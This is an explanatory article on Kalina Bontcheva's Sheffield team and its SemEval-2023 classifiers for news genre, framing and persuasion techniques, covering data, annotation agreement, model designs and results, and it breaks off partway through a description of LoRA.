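# Kalina Bontcheva's Sheffield team on detecting persuasion techniques and news framing

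## The three classification tasks and their data

Persuasion technique detection automatically labels passages that use rhetorical devices, such as loaded language or guilt by association, to sway a reader. Researchers often study it alongside the related tasks of sorting news articles by genre and identifying their frames, the aspects of an issue that an article stresses. Kalina Bontcheva's team at the University of Sheffield has built classifiers for all three tasks. Its best-known result is its entry in SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition on online news in nine languages.

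Bontcheva, Professor of Text Analysis at Sheffield, came to this work from the study of online rumours. According to the European Science-Media Hub's profile *Kalina Bontcheva*, she coordinated PHEME, an early European project on machine learning and online disinformation, and later directed WeVerify. The competition entry was part of vera.ai ("VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence"), an EU-funded project with 14 partners that ran from September 2022 until late 2025. EU DisinfoLab names her as the project's scientific director. DW Innovation stresses in *Completing vera.ai* that it was a research project, so not everything in it was meant to become a product. KInIT, a Slovak institute that also entered the competition for vera.ai, expected persuasion detection to serve as one credibility signal for media professionals. Ben Wu, Olesya Razuvayevskaya, Freddy Heppell and João A. Leite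 contributed equally to the paper on Sheffield's system, *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), which they wrote with Carolina Scarton, Bontcheva and Xingyi Song. Their entry came first in four of the 27 combinations of task and language.

### From 18 techniques to 23

Early systems for detecting propaganda judged whole articles, often on the assumption that everything from a propagandistic outlet was propaganda. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* that such outlets also run ordinary news, and that respectable outlets sometimes push an agenda. They had professional annotators mark the exact fragments in 451 English articles that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. They included only techniques that an annotator can recognise from the text alone. They excluded card stacking, the selective presentation of evidence,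 because spotting it means consulting other sources. The later competitions kept that restriction, which limits what the Sheffield classifiers can detect.

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Organisers publish labelled texts for training, withhold the labels of a separate test set, and rank teams by how well their predictions match those labels. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) expanded the 2019 collection to 536 articles and cut the list of techniques from 18 to 14. Some techniques were too rare to learn from (the 2019 articles contained 15 straw men and 2,547 cases of loaded language), so the organisers merged several and dropped one. A 2021 task on memes, where the image counts as well as the words, used 22 techniques.

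The 2023 competition brought larger changes. In *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) expanded the task from one language to nine, added genre and framing, and settled on 23 techniques. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) explain in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* that five of these were not on the 2019 list. Three are the appeals to values, to time (the claim that the moment to act has come) and to hypocrisy. The other two are consequential oversimplification, better known as the slippery slope, and questioning the reputation, which attacks someone's moral character. Appeal to hypocrisy had previously been part of whataboutism. The organisers separated them so that "you do it too" counts as an attack on the opponent, while whataboutism covers only changing the subject.

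They also relaxed the task so that systems only had to name the techniques present in each paragraph, though annotators still marked exact fragments. Of the 181 teams that registered, 41 submitted predictions.

### Genre, frame and persuasion technique

Every article has exactly one genre: opinion, objective reporting or satire. The annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), define an opinion piece as one that expresses what someone thinks or feels about a topic. Reporting gathers the relevant facts and presents the important ones. Satire is factually incorrect, but it aims to ridicule real people or institutions rather than deceive.

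Extra rules separate opinion from reporting, and they strongly favor the opinion label. An article counts as opinion if it contains even one sentence of the author's own opinion, including in the title, or if it relays what one politician said in an interview. An article about a debate counts as reporting only if it covers many speakers and includes none of the author's own views. As a result, many articles that a newspaper would print in its news pages are classed as opinion here.

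A frame is an aspect of an issue that an article selects and makes prominent. The organisers took their list of 14 from an earlier collection called the Media Frames Corpus. The frames fall roughly into four areas:

- Money and means: the economic frame, plus one for capacity and resources
- Government and law: political, public opinion, external regulation and reputation, policy prescription and evaluation, and a frame for legal and constitutional questions
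- Protection from harm: health and safety, crime and punishment, and security and defence
- Values and everyday life: cultural identity, morality, quality of life, and fairness and equality

An article can have several frames, and its main topic counts as one. Each label applies to the whole article, so an article with even one passage about costs gets the economic frame.

A persuasion technique is a particular way of using language to influence the reader. Many papers call it a propaganda technique. The 23 techniques fall into six groups.

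| Group | What the text does | Techniques in the group include |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person, group or organisation instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association |
| Justification | Backs a statement with an appeal | Appeal to authority, appeal to fear |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, whataboutism |
| Simplification | Reduces the causes, consequences or choices too far | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma |
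| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses emotive, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, repetition |

An invented passage shows the three layers together:

> The council will close Millbrook swimming pool to save £400,000 a year. These penny-pinching vandals have never cared about our children. Either we stop them on Thursday or the town will lose every public building it has.

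The genre is opinion because the author is plainly arguing for a view. The text gets the economic frame because it mentions the saving, and the policy prescription and evaluation frame because the closure is a disputed measure. "Penny-pinching vandals" is name calling. The claim that the councillors never cared about children counts as questioning their reputation, because it attacks their moral character rather than the budget. The last sentence is both a false dilemma and an appeal to fear, since the guidelines allow a fragment to have more than one label.

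If the real saving were £40,000, the passage would contain a falsehood, but its labels would stay the same. A dry sentence giving the wrong figure, with no insults or ultimatum, would not be labelled with any technique. Under the guidelines, annotators must not use outside knowledge or confuse the task with fact-checking, since a true claim can also be presented using a persuasion technique. *Prta* (2020), a paper on a tool that highlights these techniques for readers, notes that propagandist news can be true or false, and harmful or harmless. The labels "opinion" and "reporting" do not indicate whether an article is accurate, and neither do the frames or techniques. Satire is a partial exception, because its definition includes being factually incorrect.

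### The articles and their annotators

The full collection has 2,049 articles. Six languages come with training data: English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. Spanish, Greek and Georgian are zero-shot languages, meaning that they have no labelled training examples and appear only in the test set. The organisers did not reveal them until the test phase, when teams had a week to submit. Their test sets are small. Georgian has 29 articles, so labelling one more correctly raises the share of correct genre labels by over three percentage points.

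The newly collected articles date from between 2020 and mid-2022 and cover topics such as COVID-19, migration, abortion law and the war in Ukraine. The organisers give these dates for the whole collection, but most of the English articles are older. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* that they reused the earlier English corpus and adjusted its labels. The English training and development sets together hold 536 articles, the same number as the 2020 competition, whose articles date from mid-2017 to early 2019. The English test articles average about 33 marked techniques each, against 16 in the training articles, so a system tuned on the English training data faced a somewhat different kind of article in the test.

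Opinion makes up 76% of the training articles, reporting 18%, and satire under 6%. There are only 71 satirical articles across the six languages, 10 of them in English. These shares don't represent the news as a whole, because the organisers drew on both mainstream outlets and "alternative" ones that might spread disinformation and, according to their guidelines, wanted mostly polarised articles rich in persuasion techniques. The one-sentence rule for opinion also raises its share.

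About 40 people did the labelling, all native or near-native speakers of the language they worked in. Most were media analysts, fact-checkers or linguists. At least two annotators labelled each article independently. A curator, who was a more experienced annotator, then went through the differences with them and decided the final labels. Curators also compared similar fragments across the whole collection to catch inconsistent labelling.

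Before that merging, the annotators disagreed a lot about persuasion techniques. The organisers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' disagreement with what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and the recommended minimum is 0.667. The annotators scored 0.342, which means they disagreed about two thirds as much as they would have by labelling at random.

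Piskorski and colleagues reply that this figure describes the labels before a curator merged them, so it reflects the difficulty of merging more than the quality of the result. That is partly fair, since the final labels did go through discussion and a consistency check, and the organisers removed weak annotators along the way. The closest conventional figure for the final labels comes from Italian, the only language with two curators. Their agreement with each other was 0.588, which is much better but still below the threshold.

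Stefanovitch and Piskorski looked at cases where two annotators had marked nearly the same stretch of text. When at least one of them had called it loaded language, the two disagreed only 4% of the time, compared with half the time for red herring and whataboutism. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to annotators who strayed from the written definitions, including media analysts who slipped into verifying facts. Cultural differences also affected what counted as loaded language or name calling. In the earlier English project, by contrast, Da San Martino and colleagues found that annotators seldom gave the same fragment different labels; more often, one of them had missed it.

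The classifier learns from labels that trained annotators disagree about, and the competition scores it against more labels of the same kind, so some of its "errors" will be readings that a competent annotator would have defended. It is hard to say how many, because alpha can't be converted into a maximum possible score. Stefanovitch and Piskorski report that, with a few exceptions, the techniques people found easy are also the ones classifiers get right most often.

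### How the classifiers work

The teams started from pre-trained language models because there were too few labelled articles to train a model from scratch. A pre-trained model has already learned a good deal about how words relate in context, typically by predicting hidden words in a huge amount of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a small output layer that produces one score per label, then adjusts the model's weights until the scores fit the examples. For genre, the model assigns the label with the highest score. For frames and techniques, it assigns every label whose score passes a threshold, which can mean several labels or none.

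A monolingual model is pre-trained on text in one language, and a multilingual model on text in many. A multilingual model can learn from all six training languages together and then label a Georgian article without having seen a labelled Georgian example. What it learned about satire in Polish, for instance, may carry over. A monolingual model has the advantage of using all its capacity for one language, and the monolingual models for English are especially strong.

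An English model can still handle the other languages through translate-test, where an article is translated into English and then classified. Wu and colleagues did this with Google Translate for some of their submissions. For framing, they also translated the non-English training articles so that the English model could learn from them. The method depends on the translation preserving what the classifier needs. Translation should preserve a topic such as health or crime, but it might lose an insult or a slogan.

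### Micro F1 and macro F1

F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true instances that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can be calculated across many labels in two ways. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all labels and calculates one score, so common labels dominate. Macro F1 calculates a score for each label and averages them, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

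A classifier with two labels might find 60 of the 100 instances of the common label and raise 60 false alarms. If it finds none of the 10 instances of the rare label and raises no false alarms for it, its score on that label is zero by convention.

| | True instances | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
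| Rare label | 10 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 110 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Micro F1 is the pooled 0.52. Macro F1 is the average of 0.55 and 0, or 0.27. If the classifier found five of the ten rare instances while adding five false alarms, macro F1 would nearly double to 0.52, but micro F1 would rise only to 0.54.

The organisers ranked teams by macro F1 for genre and by micro F1 for frames and techniques. The choice makes a visible difference for genre, because 32 of the 54 English test articles are opinion. A program that always answers "opinion" gets a micro F1 of 0.593 but a macro F1 of 0.248. Three teams got exactly those two scores for English.

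## The 2023 systems for genre and framing

The two vera.ai teams in the competition divided the work, with KInIT concentrating on persuasion techniques and Sheffield mostly on genre and framing. All four of Sheffield's first places, one of them shared, came from those two tasks.

### The genre ensemble

Sheffield's genre classifier is an ensemble of four models that vote on each article. Ties are rare, and when one occurs, the ensemble uses the prediction of the model with the best validation score. All four start from mBERT, a multilingual version of the BERT language model. Wu and colleagues also tried XLM-RoBERTa, a newer multilingual model. It did better in some languages, but its scores fluctuated by as much as 10%, so they kept mBERT.

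Three of the four models are fully fine-tuned, meaning that training adjusts every weight. Besides the training set, the organisers had released a smaller labelled development set for checking models. The team split this development set into three parts, trained each model on the training set plus two of the parts, and checked it on the third. The held-out part differed from model to model, so the ensemble as a whole learned from every labelled article.

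The team also used the held-out part to decide which version of each model to keep. Training took 30 passes through the articles, and a developer can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best overall score. Wu and colleagues kept a separate one for each language, because scores for Polish peaked early while German and Russian needed more than 17 passes. For the zero-shot languages, they used the best overall checkpoint. A third of the German development set is only 15 articles, so chance must have influenced some of these choices.

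mBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many articles are longer. Cutting off the rest would be risky for genre, since the one sentence that makes an article an opinion piece often comes at the end. The team therefore took sentences from both the beginning and the end until it reached the limit. An opinion in the middle of a long article still goes unseen.

Satire was the hardest genre to learn because there was so little of it. The team added 203 satirical articles from an existing English collection, but satire in the other languages remained a problem. It then oversampled the rare classes, repeating their examples until the classes were balanced. The Polish training set has 104 opinion articles and 15 satirical ones, so balancing it means using each satirical article about seven times per pass. This stops the model from doing well in training by nearly always predicting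 "opinion", but it adds no new satire to learn from. One passage of the paper lists the oversampled genres as satire and opinion, which must be a slip because opinion is the majority class. The description of the experiments correctly lists satire and reporting.

The fourth model keeps mBERT's own weights fixed and trains only adapters, small modules inserted into each layer, along with the output layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed the design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. Inside mBERT, a list of 768 numbers represents each token. The adapter compresses the list to 96 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to 768 and adds it to the original list:

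output = h + W_up × f(W_down × h)

Here h is the original list, W_down and W_up are the matrices that compress and expand it, and f is the nonlinear function. The formula leaves out the bias terms, which are constants added at each step. Both matrices start close to zero, so the output is at first almost identical to h and the model behaves like the original mBERT. Training then changes the model only as much as needed to fit the examples.

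The narrow middle keeps the adapter small, at 2 × 96 × 768 + 96 + 768 = 148,320 weights including bias terms. Houlsby's design puts two adapters in each layer, one after the attention step, which combines information from different words, and one after the feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. Across mBERT's 12 layers, that makes about 3.6 million trainable weights, against well over 100 million in full fine-tuning. On a standard set of English-language tests, Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning.

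The drop in score was larger for genre, where mBERT with an adapter scored below fully fine-tuned mBERT in five of the six languages on the development set. A weaker model can still help in a vote if it makes different mistakes from the others, but Wu and colleagues report no test of the ensemble without it.

### Genre results

| Language | Test articles | Sheffield, macro F1 | Place | Best score |
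|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54 | 0.613 | 3 | 0.784 |
| French | 50 | 0.682 | 5 | 0.835 |
| German | 50 | 0.820 | 1 (joint) | 0.820 |
| Italian | 61 | 0.720 | 3 | 0.768 |
| Polish | 47 | 0.765 | 3 | 0.786 |
| Russian | 72 | 0.729 | 2 | 0.755 |
| Spanish | 30 | 0.443 | 4 | 0.563 |
| Greek | 64 | 0.687 | 6 | 0.806 |
| Georgian | 29 | 0.963 | 2 | 1.000 |

The ensemble did not win outright in any language, but it performed best across all nine. Piskorski and colleagues give its nine-language average as 0.764 in a table captioned as macro F1, but the numbers in that table are averages of micro F1. Averaging the macro scores from the individual leaderboards gives Sheffield about 0.71, compared with about 0.65 for DSHacker, the next-best team that entered every language.

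That comparison leaves out teams that skipped the zero-shot languages. The strongest of these was Hitachi, which came first in Italian and Russian. In *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), Koreeda, Yokote and colleagues calculate a macro average of 0.729 over the six training languages, against Sheffield's 0.721. They trained 930 models for genre and framing, most of them in two stages. The first stage used several languages, both tasks, or several languages and both tasks together, and the second used a single language and task.

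English was a weak point for Sheffield. The winning team in English, MELODI, started from a model already specialised in English political news, added translated articles from the other languages, and passed a sliding window over each article to use the full text. Wu and colleagues found that all their single models did worst in English on the development set, and suggested that the models focus too much on meaning to classify genre well. A simpler explanation may be that opinion makes up 88% of the English training articles but only 24% of the English development set, so a model that had learned to expect opinion would do badly. Koreeda and colleagues saw the same mismatch and built a balanced English training set, partly from outside sources. This clearly helped on the development set, but their ensemble finished only seventh in English.

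Sheffield's 0.963 in Georgian, a zero-shot language, came on an unusually easy test. It had 19 opinion articles, 10 reports and no satire, the genre that the models found hardest. Sheffield classified 28 of the 29 articles correctly, and its scores imply that the one error was an opinion article labelled as reporting. If the ensemble had labelled that article as satire instead, its macro F1 would have been about 0.66, because the average would have included a third genre with a score of zero. Something similar seems to have happened to QCRI, which scored 0.622 while FTD scored 0.888, although each classified 26 articles correctly. Sheffield's lead over nine languages doesn't depend on Georgian, since it also leads the same teams on the other eight, with 0.68 against 0.65.

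### Two ensembles for framing

The team built two ensembles of three models each for framing. The English ensemble uses RoBERTa-MUPPET, a version of the English model RoBERTa further trained on many labelled tasks at once. The team fine-tuned every weight on the English training articles and English translations of the others. It submitted this ensemble for English and, by translating the test articles into English, for Spanish, Greek and Georgian.

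The team submitted the multilingual ensemble for the other five languages. It uses XLM-RoBERTa on the original texts, and its adapters have one module per layer instead of two. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), this design performs on par with Houlsby's version. Both ensembles use only the first 512 tokens of an article, so they miss any frame that appears later.

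Before fine-tuning the multilingual models, the team continued pre-training them on texts from the task, a method called task-adaptive pre-training that needs no labels. This was meant to accustom the models to the vocabulary and style of the articles before they learned to classify them. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested the method on eight English classification tasks and found that it improved results on all of them. On identifying partisan news, which had only 515 training articles, the score rose from 86.6 to 90.4, although results varied by about five points between runs.

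Gururangan and colleagues used only the training texts, whereas Wu and colleagues used every available article, including the unlabelled test articles. Their model was therefore trained on the texts it would later classify, though without the labels. A tool for newsrooms would not have this advantage with a new article. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using the test articles also means the multilingual model's results in Spanish, Greek and Georgian are not strictly zero-shot.

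Some frames are much rarer than others. An article usually has several frames, so oversampling articles with rare frames would repeat common ones too. The team used class weighting instead. When calculating the training error, it multiplied the model's raw score for each frame by a weight inversely proportional to that frame's frequency. This improved results on rare frames such as cultural identity and public opinion, but worsened them on common ones such as political. Two models in each ensemble used class weights and one did not.

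The team compared configurations by cross-validation. It split the labelled articles into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. These are the overall scores for the multilingual models:

| XLM-RoBERTa configuration | Micro F1 | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 0.640 | 0.012 |
| Class weights, adapters | 0.643 | 0.004 |
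| Class weights, adapters, task-adaptive pre-training | 0.642 | 0.003 |
| None of the three | 0.651 | 0.002 |

Wu and colleagues describe the gain from adapters and task-adaptive pre-training as small but consistent across most languages. Overall it is 0.002, well within the spread of 0.012 between the three rounds, and adapters alone did as well as the two together. The team itself considered speed the adapters' main benefit, since quicker training left time for more experiments. With the English model, adapters lowered the overall score from 0.635 to 0.611. (The team later tested adapters against full fine-tuning more thoroughly in *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* (2023).)

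The plainest model has the highest score in the table, but it did poorly in German, scoring 0.571 against 0.644 with class weights. The team combined weighted and unweighted models because of this unevenness between languages.

### Framing results

The team submitted one ensemble per language. After the competition, it ran each ensemble on the other languages, so the ensembles can be compared on every language.

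| Language | English ensemble | Multilingual ensemble | Submitted | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.579 | 0.585 | English | 1 |
| French | 0.542 | 0.534 | Multilingual | 3 |
| German | 0.621 | 0.653 | Multilingual | 3 |
| Italian | 0.606 | 0.571 | Multilingual | 7 |
| Polish | 0.636 | 0.645 | Multilingual | 2 |
| Russian | 0.408 | 0.441 | Multilingual | 2 |
| Spanish | 0.508 | 0.520 | English | 3 |
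| Greek | 0.546 | 0.580 | English | 1 |
| Georgian | 0.654 | 0.609 | English | 1 |

Sheffield had the best average rank, about 2.6, and came first in three languages. Its main rival, MarsEclipse, won the other five training languages and had the higher average score, 0.576 against 0.570. MarsEclipse's average rank was worse, about 2.8, because it came seventh in Spanish and eighth in Greek.

Sheffield would have lost two of its wins, in Georgian and Greek, with one fewer correct frame label in each language. Its Georgian score corresponds to 35 correct labels, and with 34 it would have dropped to about 0.64, behind MarsEclipse's 0.645. In Greek it beat TeamAmpa by 0.546 to 0.544.

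Liao, Lai and Nakov (2023) describe the rival system in *MarsEclipse at SemEval-2023 Task 3*. Like Sheffield's multilingual ensemble, it uses the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, but it adds a contrastive loss, a training objective that compares pairs of articles. Training moves the model's internal representations of two articles closer together if the articles have exactly the same frames, whatever their languages. Otherwise it pushes them apart, and it pushes harder the more frames the articles differ in.

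Liao and colleagues later tested their system without this objective. Its average score across nine languages fell from 0.576 to about 0.563, but nearly all of the drop came from the 29 Georgian articles. In English, the simpler version scored 0.592, higher than Sheffield's winning entry.

### Translation against multilingual models

Cross-validation had favoured the English model for English and multilingual models for most other languages. Extra tests for the three zero-shot languages favoured translation, and the team won two of them using it. Another team, TheSyllogist, also used translate-test. In *Team TheSyllogist at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), Afzal and Nakov report a score of 0.530 in Greek, close to Sheffield's, but 0.561 in Georgian, nearly 0.1 below Sheffield's. So translation alone does not explain Sheffield's Georgian result.

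Neither ensemble was clearly better overall. The multilingual ensemble scored higher in six languages and the English ensemble in three, with averages of 0.571 and 0.567. The multilingual ensemble did slightly better even in English, which needed no translation. In Italian, translation would have lifted Sheffield from seventh to second. If the team had picked the better ensemble for each language, it would have averaged 0.581 and overtaken MarsEclipse, but it could not have known which to pick.

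Wu and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are competitive with each other, whereas earlier research on legal texts had found translation far better. Their conclusion is fair, because with 29 to 72 test articles per language, differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence that either approach is better. The ensembles also differ in more than translation. Only the multilingual one was exposed to the test articles during training, and only the English one had all its weights fine-tuned.

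For genre, the team submitted predictions on untranslated text in every language and tried translation only afterwards. Translating the French test articles into Russian raised the score by over six points out of 100, while the best translations of the English and Italian articles added about one point each.

Wu and colleagues report that translating the Spanish articles into English raised Sheffield's score from 0.687 to 0.817, but these figures are probably for Greek. On the leaderboard, Sheffield scored 0.443 in Spanish and 0.687 in Greek. Wu and colleagues also report that translation improved the Greek score by 5 to 13 points, to just over one point above the winner's. A 13-point rise from 0.687 gives 0.817, and the Greek winner scored 0.806. They left the sentence about Spanish unchanged in the published proceedings, and the size of the Spanish gain remains unclear.

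The 0.817 score should be read cautiously, even as a result for Greek alone. It is the best score among several target languages, and the team identified it from the test scores. The Greek test set has only three satirical articles, which determine a third of the macro score. Finding two of them instead of one, with no false positives, would raise macro F1 by 0.10.

### Public services and a Chinese extension

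Sheffield has turned both systems into free online services on its GATE Cloud platform. The *Multilingual News Genre Classifier* still selects sentences from both ends of an article. The *Multilingual News Article Framing Classifier* merges the 14 frames into nine, for example by combining the political, public opinion and policy frames into "Politics". GATE Cloud describes each system as having performed best on English data in the competition. This is defensible for the framing system, which placed first in English and in other languages, but English was the genre system's second-lowest score.

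The team returned to framing with *A Dataset for Analysing News Framing in Chinese Media* (Cook, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which labels 353 Chinese articles with the same 14 frames. They compared a fine-tuned version of the smaller XLM-RoBERTa model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received no labelled examples. Because the competition's test labels were still not public, they tested on its development set and on 70 of the Chinese articles. The fine-tuned model scored higher in all seven languages, with 0.739 against 0.603 in English and 0.753 against 0.560 in Chinese. GPT-4o found more of the true frames but added many that were only loosely related to the article. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o's release in 2024, so the gap may no longer exist.

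Labelled examples in the target language made a large difference. The small XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.584 in Chinese when trained only on the competition's six languages. Adding 233 Chinese articles raised that to 0.753, although its score in Russian fell from 0.584 to 0.542.

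## Detecting persuasion techniques, from the 2023 entry to the retrained classifier

Sheffield's persuasion classifier was much simpler than its ensembles for genre and framing, and it placed lower. It consisted of two models, both in the smaller "base" size. RoBERTa-base, an English model, labelled the English articles and English translations of the Spanish, Greek and Georgian ones. mBERT, the multilingual model from the genre ensemble, labelled articles in the other five languages.

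Each model classifies one paragraph at a time, using a threshold of 0.4. Wu and colleagues gave rare techniques more weight in training, as they had done with rare frames. Oversampling worked no better and took longer.

The team trained RoBERTa on the English articles alone and mBERT on the articles in all six languages. On the development set, mBERT scored higher in each of the five languages other than English when trained on all six languages than when trained on just one, by between 0.013 (Polish) and 0.060 (Russian). In English, RoBERTa scored 0.362 and the jointly trained mBERT 0.318. Because the two differ in both model and training data, this comparison doesn't show whether articles in other languages could have helped in English too, though the team later found that they do help once translated.

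### Paragraphs with no technique

Nearly half of the training paragraphs, 9,280 out of 20,207, contain no persuasion technique. The organisers' baseline system discarded them, but Wu and colleagues kept them and labelled each one with 23 zeros, one for each technique. English micro F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.362, the largest improvement the team reports for this task.

The likely reason is that a model trained only on paragraphs with a technique has no training examples where the right answer is "none", so it learns to predict at least one technique for every paragraph. The damage should then depend on how many paragraphs without a technique the test contains, and the development results roughly fit that.

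| Language | Development paragraphs with no technique | Micro F1, trained without such paragraphs | Micro F1, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65% | 0.271 | 0.362 |
| Polish | 48% | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| Russian | 40% | 0.357 | 0.375 |
| Italian | 33% | 0.441 | 0.475 |
| French | 28% | 0.413 | 0.434 |
| German | 22% | 0.408 | 0.409 |

English has the most plain paragraphs and gained by far the most, while German has the fewest and gained almost nothing. The other languages follow this pattern less closely.

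### Results and the rare techniques

KInIT's team, KInITVeraAI, won the persuasion task in six languages and had the highest average. Sheffield's average over the nine languages was 0.346, the fifth best.

| Language | Sheffield, micro F1 | Place | KInIT, micro F1 | Sheffield, macro F1 | KInIT, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.368 | 2 | 0.362 | 0.172 | 0.133 |
| French | 0.414 | 4 | 0.432 | 0.324 | 0.214 |
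| German | 0.447 | 6 | 0.513 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Italian | 0.525 | 3 | 0.550 | 0.282 | 0.214 |
| Polish | 0.347 | 7 | 0.430 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| Russian | 0.318 | 5 | 0.387 | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| Spanish | 0.275 | 9 | 0.380 | 0.130 | 0.155 |
| Greek | 0.174 | 7 | 0.267 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Georgian | 0.249 | 10 | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.328 |

The organisers ranked teams by micro F1, but Wu and colleagues also aimed for a good macro F1. They argue that a usable classifier shouldn't ignore rare techniques, because any it ignores might as well be removed from the list. Ranked by macro F1, Sheffield would have come first in French and Italian and beaten KInIT in all six training languages. Averaging the macro scores over nine languages puts it third instead of fifth. The team concedes that its rivals were probably not trying to maximise macro F1, so this comparison favours Sheffield.

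The argument is a good one for anybody who wants to use the labels, but Sheffield's classifier only partly lives up to it. These are its English development scores for the eight techniques with more than 60 examples:

| Technique | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 250 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Loaded language | 483 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Flag waving (appeals to group pride) | 96 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
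| Doubt (questioning someone's credibility) | 187 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Appeal to fear | 137 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 115 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| False dilemma | 63 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Repetition | 141 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Six techniques scored zero although they were present: appeal to hypocrisy, appeal to popularity, obfuscation, red herring, straw man and whataboutism. Together they make up only 5% of the labels, so they barely affect micro F1. Four more techniques had no examples in the English development set but also count as zeros in the macro F1 of 0.15, which rises to 0.18 when averaged over the 19 techniques that were present. Some of the scores for rare techniques are also close to meaningless. The F1 of 0.29 for guilt by association comes from finding one example out of four and raising two false alarms.

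Rarity explains part of this. Whataboutism appears in about 0.5% of labelled training paragraphs, compared with 22% for loaded language. Reading one paragraph at a time must also lower the scores. An insult is visible in the sentence that contains it, but a straw man misstates something an opponent said, perhaps several paragraphs earlier. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that whataboutism, red herrings and straw men are hard even for human annotators because they have to keep track of the wider argument. Repetition scored only 0.16 even though it was common in the development set. The guidelines define it as repeating a message introduced earlier, and the earlier passage may lie outside the paragraph given to the model.

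Across all techniques, the classifier's precision on English paragraphs was 0.31, so roughly seven in ten of the labels it assigned did not match the annotators' labels.

### The decision to translate

Sheffield trailed KInIT most in the zero-shot languages, where it averaged 0.233 to KInIT's 0.368. In the six training languages, it averaged 0.403 to KInIT's 0.446.

Wu and colleagues tested mBERT on each of the six languages after training it on the other five. Scores fell for every held-out language, from 0.375 to 0.186 for Russian and from 0.434 to 0.358 for French, the least affected. The team concluded that mBERT would do badly on Spanish, Greek and Georgian, so they used RoBERTa on English translations instead.

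The experiment shows that mBERT performs poorly on a language it has no labelled examples for, but not that translation works better. The team could have tested this by translating the Russian development paragraphs into English, running RoBERTa on them and comparing the result with 0.186, but the paper reports no such test for persuasion.

Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023) at KInIT compared the two approaches in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*. They trained the large version of RoBERTa on English translations of all the articles, and the large version of XLM-RoBERTa on the originals. They then tuned the classification threshold. Lowering it finds more true instances but also produces more false alarms, and the best value on the development set was 0.29.

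| Model | Micro F1 before tuning | Micro F1 at threshold 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, English translations | 0.404 | 0.458 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, original languages | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| Both combined | 0.477 | 0.482 |

Hromadka and colleagues simulated the zero-shot languages by withholding two languages from training. The best threshold then dropped to 0.25, because the model's confidence was lower in languages it had not trained on. They submitted a single multilingual model with thresholds of 0.30 for the six training languages and 0.28 for the others. They chose not to tune a separate threshold for each technique and language. Doing so would have raised their development scores but probably overfitted the data.

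Translation lowered KInIT's score by about 0.03 once both models had a tuned threshold, far less than the 0.208 gap between the two teams in Georgian. The KInIT comparison covers only languages with training data, and translating from Georgian may well lower scores more than translating from French. Even so, other differences probably mattered more. Model size alone made a large difference in KInIT's tests, where the base version of RoBERTa scored 0.268 and the large version 0.404. Sheffield also trained its RoBERTa only on the original English articles, which contain less than half of the labelled collection's paragraphs. The team's English framing ensemble, which did well with translation, had neither limitation.

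### Retraining with LoRA

The two vera.ai teams then combined their experience in *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, which PLOS ONE published in 2024. Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues, including Ivan Srba of KInIT, returned to all three tasks. They used XLM-RoBERTa-large throughout and adopted KInIT's threshold of 0.30 for persuasion. They mainly wanted to know whether methods that train fewer weights could match full fine-tuning of all the model's roughly 560 million. They tested adapters, as in 2023, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

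LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a large matrix W₀. LoRA adds a second path beside that step:

output = W₀x + (α / r) × BAx

Matrix A compresses x to r numbers, and matrix B expands the result to the original length. Training changes only A and B. The number r is called the rank, and the constant α controls the strength of the correction.

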